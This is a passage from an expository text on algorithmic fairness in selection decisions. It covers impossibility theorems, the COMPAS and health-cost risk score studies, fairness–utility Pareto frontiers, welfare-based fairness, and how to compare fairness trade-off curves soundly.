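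If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, their false positive rates must be proportional to $p/(1-p)$. In the worked pool, $p/(1-p)$ is 1 for A and 1/3 for B, so A's false positive rate (10%) is three times B's (3.3%). In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal PPV and TPR, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

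The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the selector makes no false positives. A selector with few places might sometimes come close to making none, because it needs only enough near-certain candidates to fill those places.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores. Three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that the average score of qualified people is the same in both groups, and that the average score of unqualified people is also the same in both groups.

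The proof fits in a few lines. Calibration makes a group's scores add up to its number of qualified members. If qualified people average $x$ and unqualified people average $y$, then $px + (1-p)y = p$, so

$$y = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-x).$$

For groups with different base rates, these are two lines with different slopes. They meet only at $x=1$ and $y=0$, where every qualified person scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The worked pool's scores are calibrated, but qualified people average 0.59 in A and 0.53 in B, and unqualified people average 0.41 in A and 0.16 in B. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the scores are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

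Calibrated scores can produce decisions with equal error rates, although readers often take these theorems to mean they can't. Petersen and colleagues point out that the conflict arises only when both conditions apply to the scores or both apply to the decisions. An employer with calibrated scores can equalise the error rates by selecting differently within each group. In the worked pool, the most successful way to do this gives about 136 places to A's top band and 64 to a mixture of stronger and weaker candidates from B.

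| A and B | Top band (150 and 50) | Equal selection rates (120 and 80) | Equalised odds (136 and 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 25% and 12.5% | 20% and 20% | 23% and 16% |
| True positive rate | 40% and 40% | 32% and 58% | 36% and 36% |
| False positive rate | 10% and 3.3% | 8% and 7.3% | 9% and 9% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% and 80% | 80% and 72.5% | 80% and 57% |

Equalised odds gives B 14 more places than the top-band selection, but fewer qualified members of B get in (about 36 instead of 40). The extra places go to people who would fail. Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates, and because B's rate is lower than A's, the only way to equalise them is to select more unqualified people from B or fewer from A.

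### One cut-off, different error rates

The true positive rates in the top-band selection are equal only because, in the invented numbers, 40% of the qualified people in each group are in the top band. If the employer had 600 places and still took the highest scorers, the true positive rate would be 90% in A and 70% in B. The employer would hold everyone to the same standard in both cases, but would pass an equal opportunity test only in the top-band selection.

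Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Unequal treatment would show up at the margin, among people who only just get in or only just miss out. Error rates also count people far from the cut-off, whose numbers depend on who applied. Suppose another 100 people from B join the pool in the worked example, each with a 10% chance of being qualified, and the same 200 people are selected as before. B now has 110 qualified applicants, so its true positive rate drops from 40% to 36%. An employer that encouraged these long-shot applicants to apply would therefore look less fair by this measure.

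In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) base their case against equal error rates on this problem. In the Broward County data, 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the right cut-off is a 25% risk. The way to equalise the false positive rates with the least loss of utility is then to detain white defendants above a 17% risk and black defendants above 31%. (One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but the argument only works this way round.) Judges would detain some white defendants below the 25% cut-off and release some black defendants above it, and Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the victims of violent crime often come from the offender's own community.

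Hardt and colleagues see a gap in error rates as a sign that the decision maker predicts one group less well. Under their requirement, poor predictions hurt the decision maker, which gives it a reason to collect better data. The Florida data don't fit this explanation. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that a risk score ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time for black defendants and 75% for white defendants, so the predictions were about equally good despite the large gap in false positive rates. When they blurred the scores of black defendants by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together, the false positive rates became equal only once the 76% had dropped to 57%, barely better than guessing. An auditor who checked only false positive rates would have mistaken these worse predictions for an improvement.

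Error rates are still useful. Applicants care about their chances, and someone who would have succeeded but didn't get in has lost something, whatever the cause. But a gap in true positive rates is no better than a gap in selection rates as proof that the selector used a double standard.

### When one group is harder to predict

Sometimes the decision maker knows less about one group, as when a hospital has sparser medical records for some patients. Equal opportunity is meant to help in such cases, but Bachmat and Livni Navon show that it can overcorrect when places are limited.

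Suppose an employer has 60 places to fill from two groups of 500 people, each with 100 qualified people. The employer can tell exactly who is qualified in the first group but has no information about the second, so everyone in the second group scores 0.2. Taking the highest scorers fills all 60 places from the first group and finds 60 qualified people. Equal selection rates would give each group 30 places and find 36 qualified people. Equal opportunity would give the first group 10 places and the second 50, because it takes 50 random picks from the second group to find as many qualified people as 10 picks from the first, and would find 20 qualified people in total.

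In this example, equal opportunity moves more places than demographic parity, and it selects a third as many qualified people as the unconstrained rule. The loss grows without limit as qualified people become rarer in both groups. The employer would have a strong reason to learn more about the second group, because five in six places would depend on luck until it did.

Bachmat and Livni Navon propose counting only the qualified people within reach, meaning those the employer would find if it gave every place to that group. In the example, there are 60 such people in the first group and 12 in the second. Selecting the same share of them from each group leads to 30 places per group, and they prove that the loss under this rule is always bounded. The top-band selection in the worked pool satisfies ordinary equal opportunity but fails this version. Giving all 200 places to one group would find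 150 qualified people in A or 80 in B, so the selection finds 80% of those within reach in A and only 50% in B.

Equal opportunity has been adapted to a single vacancy in different ways. *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) keeps the original comparison, which is between a qualified individual's chances of selection in each group. Khalili and colleagues instead require that the post be equally likely to go to a qualified person from either group. The two requirements agree only when both groups have the same number of qualified applicants. In the worked pool, where A has 300 qualified applicants and B has 100, giving each of them the same chance makes the post three times as likely to go to a qualified person from A as to a qualified person from B.

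### Outcomes nobody sees

To calculate a true positive rate, an employer needs to know how many qualified people it rejected, but it rarely finds out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Equal opportunity can't be meaningfully tested on accepted applicants alone. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the gap among them is always zero, because every qualified person among them was accepted. The PPV doesn't have this problem, because it needs only the outcomes of the people selected.

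Lenders have long dealt with missing outcomes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes two of their methods. The "known good-bad" approach builds and tests a model on accepted borrowers as if they were the whole population. Reject inference estimates the missing outcomes, for example by extrapolating from accepted borrowers who resemble the rejected ones.

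Estimating the missing outcomes works only if the estimates are accurate for the rejected members of both groups, which is often in doubt. If biased ratings had held back the 50 members of B in the middle band, as in the earlier example, B would actually have 110 qualified applicants and a true positive rate of 36%. An employer that estimated the missing outcomes from its own scores would still get 40% for both groups and conclude that it was treating them equally.

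Filling a few of the places by lottery from among the rejected applicants would provide better evidence, but it would take time. Of 20 people chosen this way from the pool in the worked example, about six would be qualified, which is far too few to compare two groups. For some rejected applicants the outcome may not exist, since nobody can say for certain how a person would have done in a job they never held.

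### Predicting cost instead of illness

Health care is often easier to study, because records continue for patients who don't get a place. Researchers can also use these records to see when a selector has predicted the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Their data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

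The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both races. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Yet at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Measurements of blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

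The software underestimated Black patients' needs because it predicted cost, and Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. This happened even though the cost predictions were accurate and the software never used race as an input. To explain the difference in cost, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty and to worse relations between Black patients and the health system.

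They then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure relies on hindsight, because the swaps used patients' actual illnesses. A second experiment better shows what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and compared the patients who scored above the 97th percentile on each.

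| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the outcome from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The patients selected after the change accounted for less of the spending but more of the illness, so whether the change reduced utility depends on how utility is defined.

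An auditor who used the software's own definition of need would not have caught the problem with any of the usual comparisons. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically identified, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times that of White patients. A demographic parity audit would have suggested that the software favoured them. An equal opportunity audit that counted high-cost patients as "qualified" would have missed sick people who had received little care.

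The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later used the same three outcomes to test AEquity, a method for spotting a biased outcome. It found that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the fairest of the three. Someone still has to propose the outcomes to compare. A count of chronic conditions is also imperfect, because patients need to see a doctor to get a diagnosis.

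### Which selections suit which metric?

The case for demographic parity is strongest where outcome data are missing or untrustworthy. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and admissions, where the law or the institution may want equal proportions. It can also account for injustice that equal opportunity leaves out. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of disabled people who struggle to repay loans because employers discriminate against them. A lender that satisfies equal opportunity can still reject them because they would default. But a loan they can't repay could leave them worse off, so this argument applies better when being selected helps people even if they don't succeed, as with a free training course.

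Equal opportunity suits selections where the outcome is reliable and becomes known for nearly everyone, and where mistakes mainly harm the people wrongly left out. When a clinic allocates specialist appointments, for example, patients who miss out and turn out to have the disease will usually appear in later records, and an unnecessary appointment does little harm. Comparing true positive rates then measures what patients care about, which is whether a sick person's chance of being seen depends on their group.

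False positives matter more when selection is a burden. A tax office choosing whom to investigate should check whether honest people in one group are investigated more often than honest people in another, and equalised odds includes that comparison. Equalised odds is less appealing for jobs and university places because it can require a selector to take more people who will fail.

Predictive parity helps anyone who has to act on the result. A judge who sees a high-risk label needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant. But predictive parity offers little protection to people who aren't selected. If the employer in the worked pool had only 100 places and gave 95 to A's top band and five to B's, 80% of the people selected from each group would be qualified, but the true positive rates would be 25% for A and 4% for B.

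Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend starting with accurate estimates of each person's chances rather than with any of these metrics. The estimates should use group membership if it improves them, and one threshold should then apply to everyone. This approach has a strong claim to fairness when the estimates are accurate and mistakes harm everyone about equally. They accept that scarce resources can justify giving priority to some groups, for instance when a lender has more creditworthy applicants than money to lend. Any selection with more qualified applicants than places has the same scarcity.

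## Which selection rule gives the most utility at each level of fairness?

An employer can equalise selection rates between groups and still waste talent by choosing carelessly within each group. Wilms and Heitz use dominance to rule out such wasteful choices. One selection rule dominates another if it does at least as well on both fairness and utility, and better on at least one of them. The rules that no other rule dominates make up the Pareto frontier. Any rule that beats a frontier rule on one measure does worse on the other.

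### Building the frontier for the worked pool

We can build the frontier by starting with the top-band selection and replacing members of A with members of B, one at a time. All 50 members of B in the top band are already selected, so the best candidates left in B are the 50 in the middle band. Each of them has a 0.6 chance of success and replaces someone with a 0.8 chance, so each replacement lowers the expected number of qualified people selected by 0.2. After 50 replacements, only B's lowest band remains. Its members have a 0.1 chance of success, so each further replacement lowers the expected number by 0.7.

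| Replacements | Places for A and B | Expected qualified | Selection rate in A minus B | Selection-rate ratio | Utility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 and 50 | 160 | 12.5 points | 0.50 | 1 |
| 20 | 130 and 70 | 156 | 4.2 points | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 120 and 80 | 154 | 0 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 100 and 100 | 150 | −8.3 points | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 50 and 150 | 115 | −29.2 points | 0.22 | 0.72 |
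| 150 | 0 and 200 | 80 | −50 points | 0 | 0.50 |

Twenty replacements raise the selection-rate ratio just above four-fifths (19 would leave it at 0.79). Thirty replacements give demographic parity, and 50 give the two groups equal representation.

Each replacement lowers A's selection rate by 1/600 and raises B's by 1/400, which changes the risk difference by about 0.42 percentage points. At first, each one-point change means selecting 0.48 fewer qualified people. After 50 replacements, it means selecting 1.68 fewer, so the line falls three and a half times as steeply. By the last row, the employer selects no more qualified people than a lottery would.

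Some rows in the table are not on the frontier. If fairness means a risk difference close to zero, the frontier ends at 30 replacements, because the 31st lowers utility and opens a gap in the other direction. If fairness means equal representation, the frontier ends at 50 replacements. An employer with either aim would stop before utility starts to fall steeply.

Equal selection rates would reduce utility more if the same employer had more places. With 400 places, the highest scorers would be everyone in the top two bands, including 280 qualified people. Equal selection rates would then require moving 60 places from members of A who score 0.6 to members of B who score 0.1. The employer would select 30 fewer qualified people, a reduction of 11%, compared with less than 4% when there are 200 places.

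The frontier also depends on the fairness metric. Equal opportunity requires no loss of utility in this pool, because the top-band selection, which has the highest utility, already satisfies it. That selection therefore dominates every rule that does worse on either utility or fairness. Equalised odds reduces utility more than demographic parity does, since the best selection that satisfies it contains only about 145 qualified people.

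### Why the best rule takes the top scorers in each group

In the table, the employer always replaces the weakest selected member of A with the strongest remaining member of B. A short exchange argument shows that no other method gives more utility at the same level of fairness.

With 200 places, demographic parity requires selecting 120 people from A and 80 from B. Suppose such a selection includes a member of B who scores 0.1 and leaves out another who scores 0.6. Swapping them raises expected utility by 0.5 and doesn't change either group's selection rate, because both belong to B. A swap like this raises expected utility whenever someone left out scores higher than someone selected from the same group. The best selection therefore takes the 120 highest scorers in A and the 80 highest in B.

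The argument works for any split of the places, and for any metric that depends only on how many people are selected from each group, including the selection-rate ratio and F. An employer can therefore find the whole frontier by checking 201 splits, from no places for B to all 200, and discarding the dominated ones.

The rule amounts to a group-specific threshold, a cut-off score that may differ between groups. For demographic parity in the worked pool, the thresholds are 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, with a lottery for people exactly at the threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that such rules give the most utility under demographic parity, whether the number of people selected is fixed or follows from costs and benefits. Their proof assumes a continuous spread of scores, which avoids ties.

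They also proved it for equal false positive rates, where a one-for-one swap isn't enough because it changes the number of false positives. Suppose a court detains two defendants who each have a 10% risk of violent crime and releases three from the same group who each have a 40% risk. Detaining the three instead of the two would leave the expected number of false positives at 1.8 (3 × 0.6 instead of 2 × 0.9), but it would prevent 1.2 crimes on average instead of 0.2.

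A third version of the theorem covers conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates only among people who share a characteristic that can legitimately affect selection. The thresholds then depend on that characteristic as well as on the group.

### The cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much utility would be lost if judges in Broward County used these rules to decide whom to detain before trial. They used records of 3,377 black and white defendants and trained their own model, which did not use race, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. Each rule detained 30% of defendants, roughly the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

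| Requirement | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

A "low-risk" detainee is someone the rule without a fairness requirement would have released. Since every rule detains the same number of people, each low-risk detainee takes the place of a higher-risk defendant who goes free. The last requirement reduces utility the least because it still lets judges detain people with many convictions more often than people with few.

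Without any fairness requirement, the rule detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% and 14%, respectively. Closing the 22-point gap in overall detention rates would increase violent crime by an estimated 9%.

These figures come from one county and count arrests, not crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods could distort arrest records, though they think this matters less for violent crime than for minor offences. Their measure of utility treats every detention as equally harmful, even though detaining a child's only carer does more harm than detaining someone without dependants. They call this measure "immediate utility" because it leaves out long-term effects.

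### What makes fairness cheap or expensive

Requiring equal selection rates means the employer in the worked example selects six fewer qualified people. We can also calculate this from a cut-off of 0.7, halfway between the two bands. The 30 members of A who lose their places are each 0.1 above the cut-off, and the 30 members of B who gain them are each 0.1 below it, so the 60 distances add up to 6.

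Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved a general version of this for decisions without a limit on places. If $p_i$ is a person's chance of success and $c$ is the cut-off that would apply without a fairness requirement, then

$$\text{cost of fairness} = \sum_{\text{people whose decision changes}} |p_i - c|.$$

(They divide by the size of the population, and the formula needs an extra term if the rule uses lotteries.) Increasing fairness loses little utility if it changes decisions about people close to the cut-off, and much more if it changes decisions about people far from it. This explains the difference between 200 and 400 places in the worked pool. With 200 places, the next members of B in line score 0.6, and with 400 they score 0.1.

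The total loss of utility also depends on how many decisions have to change, and therefore on how closely success and group membership are related. In one of Menon and Williamson's illustrations, people are spread evenly along a scale from −1 to 1, and everyone above 0 is qualified. If everyone above 0 also belongs to one group and everyone below 0 to the other, selecting the qualified people produces a gap of 100 percentage points. If the boundary between the groups moves up to 0.5, the same rule selects all of the upper group and a third of the lower one, so the gap falls to 67 points with no loss of utility. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) also concludes that the utility lost to fairness constraints depends on how the target and the sensitive attribute are aligned.

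Ties can also make fairness free, as they do in the worked pool when there are 250 places.

Once increasing fairness starts to reduce utility, each further step reduces it by at least as much as the one before, because the best rule makes the changes that lose the least utility first. Menon and Williamson proved this for the risk difference but warn that it need not hold for the selection-rate ratio. In the worked pool, every replacement loses the same amount of utility, but raising the ratio from 0.5 to 0.75 takes about 17 replacements, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 takes only about 13. Whether further gains in fairness appear to take more or less utility can therefore depend partly on which fairness measure is plotted.

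Their best rule has a simple form. If $q$ is the chance that a person belongs to the favoured group, $\bar q$ is that group's share of the pool and $\lambda$ is the weight on fairness, then for the risk difference the decision maker should select anyone with

$$p > c + \lambda(q - \bar q).$$

If the decision maker knows everyone's group, $q$ is 1 or 0, and the rule reduces to one threshold per group, with the two thresholds $\lambda$ apart. In the worked pool, $c = 0.72$ and $\lambda = 0.2$ give thresholds of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B.

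### When fairness means equal benefit

Wilms and Heitz also build frontiers for fairness scores based on the separate payoffs they assign to the people affected. Such a score can measure the gap between the groups' average payoffs or depend only on the worst-off group. Selection rates fit this scheme, as do other familiar metrics. For example, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that comparing average payoffs among unqualified people amounts to comparing false positive rates, as long as selection has the same effect on them in both groups.

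Suppose being selected from the example pool is worth 1 to someone who succeeds and −1 to someone who fails. With equal selection rates, the average payoff is 0.12 in A and 0.09 in B, because a larger share of the people selected from B fail. Bringing both averages to 0.10 takes 50 replacements. The employer therefore loses ten qualified people under equal benefit, compared with six under equal selection rates.

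Wilms and Heitz prove that every rule on the frontier uses a single cut-off in each group. They use another exchange argument, adjusting the selection chances of two sets of people in the same group so that the group's average payoff, and therefore the fairness score, stays the same. Unless the group already has a single cut-off, some such adjustment raises the decision maker's utility. The theorem applies to both partial and complete fairness, and to any method of building the decision system.

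However, the cut-off can be a maximum instead of a minimum, so that the rule accepts a group's least qualified members and rejects its best. This happens in their simulated example, where the decision maker again gains 1 from a success and loses 0.5 from a failure, while the person selected gains 1 by succeeding or loses 1 by failing. The rules on the frontier reduce the gap by lowering the better-off group's average payoff. They do this first by also accepting its weakest members, most of whom will fail and be worse off. Once they accept the whole group, they can lower its average further only by rejecting its best members.

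Rejecting the strongest candidates then loses the least utility for a given reduction in the group's total payoff. Rejecting someone with a 90% chance of success lowers the decision maker's utility by 0.85 and the group's total payoff by 0.8. Rejecting someone with a 60% chance lowers them by only 0.4 and 0.2, so the decision maker would have to reject four such people, losing 1.6 in utility, to reduce the group's total by the same 0.8. In the simulation, every rule on the frontier with a gap below 0.18 has a maximum cut-off for the better-off group.

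*Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) describes a related practice, cherry-picking, in which a model selects worse candidates from a minority over better ones from the same minority. Favier and Calders argue that optimising for a fairness metric may produce cherry-picking, although researchers have often assumed that only a malicious designer would do it. Wilms and Heitz's example supports their argument. Cherry-picking can't happen when the metric compares selection rates, because everyone selected counts the same and the decision maker has no reason to prefer a weaker candidate. It can happen under Wilms and Heitz's unconditional payoff comparisons when selection harms people with a low chance of success and helps those with a high one. A designer who uses such a metric could prevent cherry-picking by allowing only minimum cut-offs, but in the simulation this greatly increased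 the utility lost in reaching complete fairness.

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) finds a similar levelling down when fairness means equal error rates. If the decision maker knows everyone's group and has no limit on places, each group can have its own best rule without affecting the other. Every point on the paper's frontier gives the group with more errors the lowest error rate it can have, so the only way to narrow the gap is to make more mistakes about the other group. When places are limited, a place that A loses goes to someone in B, so the case for giving up utility for fairness is stronger than when the decision maker could accept everybody.

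### What if the employer can't use group membership?

These results assume that the decision maker knows each person's chance of success and can treat the groups differently. Finding the frontier takes less information because, as Wilms and Heitz show, it depends only on how the chances of success are distributed within each group. The table of score bands is enough to find it for the pool in the worked example, but a real employer would have to estimate the distributions from data, which adds errors.

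Better information can move the frontier. An employer with perfect foresight could choose 120 qualified people from A and 80 from B, so demographic parity would not reduce utility. Discrimination can be hard to see, however, when a decision-maker ignores information it has. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court that detains anyone with a risk above 30%, where 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend. The court sorts black defendants into risk levels of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores what it knows about individual white defendants and scores them all at 20%. It never detains a white defendant, even though its scores are calibrated and it applies the same threshold to everyone.

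Decision-makers are often not free to treat groups differently. US law bars employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that courts would apply their strictest standard of review to race-specific thresholds for detention.

Fairness can reduce utility much more when the selection rule cannot use group membership. Suppose the employer in the worked pool can use only the scores. Three-quarters of the people in each of the top and middle bands belong to A, so replacing people from one band with people from the other would not help B. The only score that favours B is 0.1, which nobody in A has. The best way to equalise the expected selection rates is to choose 160 people from the top band by lottery and give the other 40 places to people who score 0.1. This selection contains 132 qualified people instead of 154, and passes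 over everyone who scores 0.6. Menon and Williamson's formula leads to the same choice, because anyone who scores 0.1 must belong to B.

A selection rule can set a different threshold for each group even if its prediction model doesn't use group membership as an input. Wilms and Heitz used the Adult census data to compare such a rule with PF-SMG, an earlier method that trains models to balance accuracy against the gap in selection rates. PF-SMG didn't use the sensitive attribute as an input either. Wilms and Heitz tried 100 thresholds for each group, 10,000 pairs in all, and their trade-off frontier was clearly better than PF-SMG's.

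Part of the advantage did not come from using group membership. At the point of highest accuracy, the best rule is the same for both groups, and PF-SMG still did worse because its cut-off was not sharp. When Wilms and Heitz compared rules with a gap of 5 percentage points, they found that PF-SMG had in effect lowered the threshold for one group and raised it for the other, using other features to tell the groups apart. They expect other methods that search for the frontier to do the same, but acknowledge that one example is only anecdotal evidence. If they are right, a ban on group-specific thresholds will be hard to enforce by checking a model's inputs, and courts will have to decide whether a model that infers group membership from other features breaks the ban.

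### Choosing a point on the frontier

The frontier narrows the choice of selection rule, and an outside requirement sometimes decides among the rules that remain. An employer that wants a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8 would stop at 20 replacements, and one committed to equal selection rates would stop at 30. The frontier also helps show whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, since it may be possible to make a rule below the frontier fairer without losing utility.

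Another approach is to decide how much utility a reduction in unfairness is worth. If the employer in the worked pool would give up fewer than 0.48 qualified people to close the gap by one point, it should keep the top-band selection. If it would give up more, it should equalise selection rates. Because the frontier is a straight line between those two rules, no weighting of the gap makes 20 replacements the single best choice. The best choice also depends on the formula that combines the two aims. *FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) uses a single weight that runs from zero, where only accuracy counts, to infinity, where only fairness does, but it squares both the error rate and the unfairness. Squaring makes small gaps count for very little, so it favours rules that close most of the gap but not all of it.

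One objection to both approaches is that they plot the decision maker's utility against a gap between groups and leave out how the decision affects the people selected or rejected. In *When fairness metrics fail*, Fadina and Schmidt (2024) give the example of a college that satisfies demographic parity exactly by admitting the same share of two groups, whose completion rates differ by 20 percentage points. If the college admits 80% of each group, and a completed degree has a monetary value of 170,000 while every other outcome is worth nothing, applicants in the group with the higher completion rate gain 27,200 more on average than applicants in the other group.

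Fadina and Schmidt also prove that a tiny difference in probabilities can go with an arbitrarily large difference in welfare if the stakes are large enough. Their more practical result is that the disadvantage can't exceed $3\varepsilon K$ if the relevant differences in probability are at most $\varepsilon$ and the relevant differences in utility are at most $K$. Small gaps in selection rates alone don't guarantee this, because the probabilities of success and failure have to be close too.

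Economists have a longer tradition of choosing between outcomes by their effect on everyone's welfare. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, apply one of its standard tools, alpha fairness, to selection with a fixed number of places. If $u_i$ is the welfare of person $i$, the aim is to maximise

$$W_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i u_i^{1-\alpha},$$

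or the sum of the logarithms of $u_i$ when $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0$ this is simply total welfare. As $\alpha$ rises, gains to people who are badly off count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off person matters. Chen and colleagues show that the best selection comes from calculating how much $W_\alpha$ would rise if each person got a place, and then taking the people with the largest increases.

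In the worked pool, suppose members of A have a welfare of 1 without a place, members of B have 0.5, and a place raises a person's welfare by their chance of success. At $\alpha = 0$, a member of A who scores 0.8 comes before a member of B who scores 0.6. At $\alpha = 1$, the increases in log welfare are $\log(1.8/1) = 0.59$ and $\log(1.1/0.5) = 0.79$, so the member of B comes first. The two tie at about $\alpha = 0.5$, the only point where demographic parity is optimal. As $\alpha$ passes this point, the best selection jumps from no replacements to 50. Above about $\alpha = 2.3$, even B's lowest band comes before A's top band, so B gets all 200 places and only 80 of the people selected are qualified.

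Chen and colleagues found that demographic parity usually corresponds to a fairly low $\alpha$. The value is 0.83 in one scenario where members of the disadvantaged group gain somewhat less from being selected and 60% of people get a place. At $\alpha = 1$, the most widely defended value, the best policy often selects the disadvantaged group at a higher rate than everyone else. When selection can harm people, demographic parity may not correspond to any $\alpha$. In a scenario where a third of the disadvantaged group would be worse off with a mortgage and the lender has to approve 80% of applicants, no value of $\alpha$ leads to equal rates, because equal rates would require lending to people whom the loans would harm.

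This method answers the objection about the people affected, but it requires estimates of how well off each person is and how much a place would help them. The results can change a lot with those estimates. The method also counts only the applicants' welfare, so an employer using it would still have to decide how much weight to give its own interest in hiring qualified people.

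## When is a comparison of fair selection methods by their trade-off curves sound?

We could calculate the frontier for the pool in the worked example because we knew everyone's chance of success. Researchers who compare real methods have only past data, so they run each method many times and plot the results. One method's curve may lie above another's because the method loses less utility for the same fairness, or because it started from a better model, accepted a different number of people or happened to do well on the test data.

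### How researchers measure a curve

Most methods have a setting that controls how much fairness counts, either a constraint, such as a maximum gap in selection rates, or a penalty, which is a weight on unfairness. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026), for example, uses seven penalties from 0.01 to 500 in one of its tests. The researcher applies the version produced by each setting to held-out data (records not used in training), plots utility against the gap, and then removes every dominated version. *FairPOT* (2025) builds its frontier this way, using one measure of how well the scores rank people and another of how much that ranking quality differs between groups.

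Suppose a researcher tests two methods, P and Q, on the applicants in the worked pool, with 200 places each time. The results are invented for illustration.

| Method | Penalty | Risk difference | Qualified people selected | On the method's curve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 12.5 points | 158 | Yes |
| P | 1 | 10 points | 157 | Yes |
| P | 5 | 7.5 points | 152 | No |
| P | 10 | 5 points | 153 | Yes |
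| P | 100 | 5 points | 149 | No |
| Q | 0 | 12.5 points | 155 | Yes |
| Q | 1 | 5 points | 154 | Yes |
| Q | 10 | 0 | 151 | Yes |

Methods can be soundly compared only at equal gaps, because the same penalty can leave different gaps. For example, a penalty of 10 leaves a gap of 5 points with method P and none with method Q. Researchers often join neighbouring points with straight lines, which is legitimate if the employer would accept choosing between the two rules they represent by lottery.

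### Curves that cross, stop early or overlap

The two curves cross at a gap of about 6.5 points. P finds more qualified people when the employer tolerates a larger gap, and Q finds more when the employer doesn't, so neither method is better overall.

P's curve also stops at 5 points, where its selection-rate ratio is 0.77, so it doesn't show how P would perform for an employer aiming for a ratio of four-fifths. P may be unable to reach a higher ratio, or the researcher may not have tried the right settings.

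Some researchers summarise each curve by the area between it and the corner of the plot with low accuracy and a large gap. This area grows with a curve's length as well as its height. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) compare their method, GFB, with four others. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, FairBiNN has a larger area than GFB (0.89 against 0.86) because its curve reaches smaller gaps. At gaps where both curves have points, GFB is often more accurate. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore add a second area, measured from the ideal corner, which grows when a method produces poor results at some settings. It is 0.26 for FairBiNN and 0.10 for GFB.

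The differences between P and Q are also far too small to trust. If 200 people each have an 80% chance of success, the number who succeed has a standard error of about 5.7, so one pool may contain 150 successes and the next 170. Even the true loss from equal selection rates in the worked pool, which is six qualified people, is hard to detect against this noise.

Testing both rules on the same applicants reduces the noise in the comparison. The top-band and equal-rates selections share 170 people, whose outcomes affect both results equally. The difference between the results therefore depends only on the 30 people who lose places and the 30 who gain them, and its standard error is about 3.5. A difference of six would still be less than two standard errors from zero. Averaged over ten pools of this size, the difference would have a standard error of 1.1.

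Removing dominated points makes the problem worse, because the versions that remain were partly selected for good luck. If a researcher tested 20 equally good methods on separate pools and each found 160 qualified people on average, the best of the 20 results would average about 171. The remedy is to choose the versions on one dataset, usually called the validation set, and report their results on another.

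### Two errors in earlier comparisons

The simplest fair method is to train the best model available and then adjust its thresholds for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this in 2016 for equalised odds, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested such claims and identified two common errors in the comparisons.

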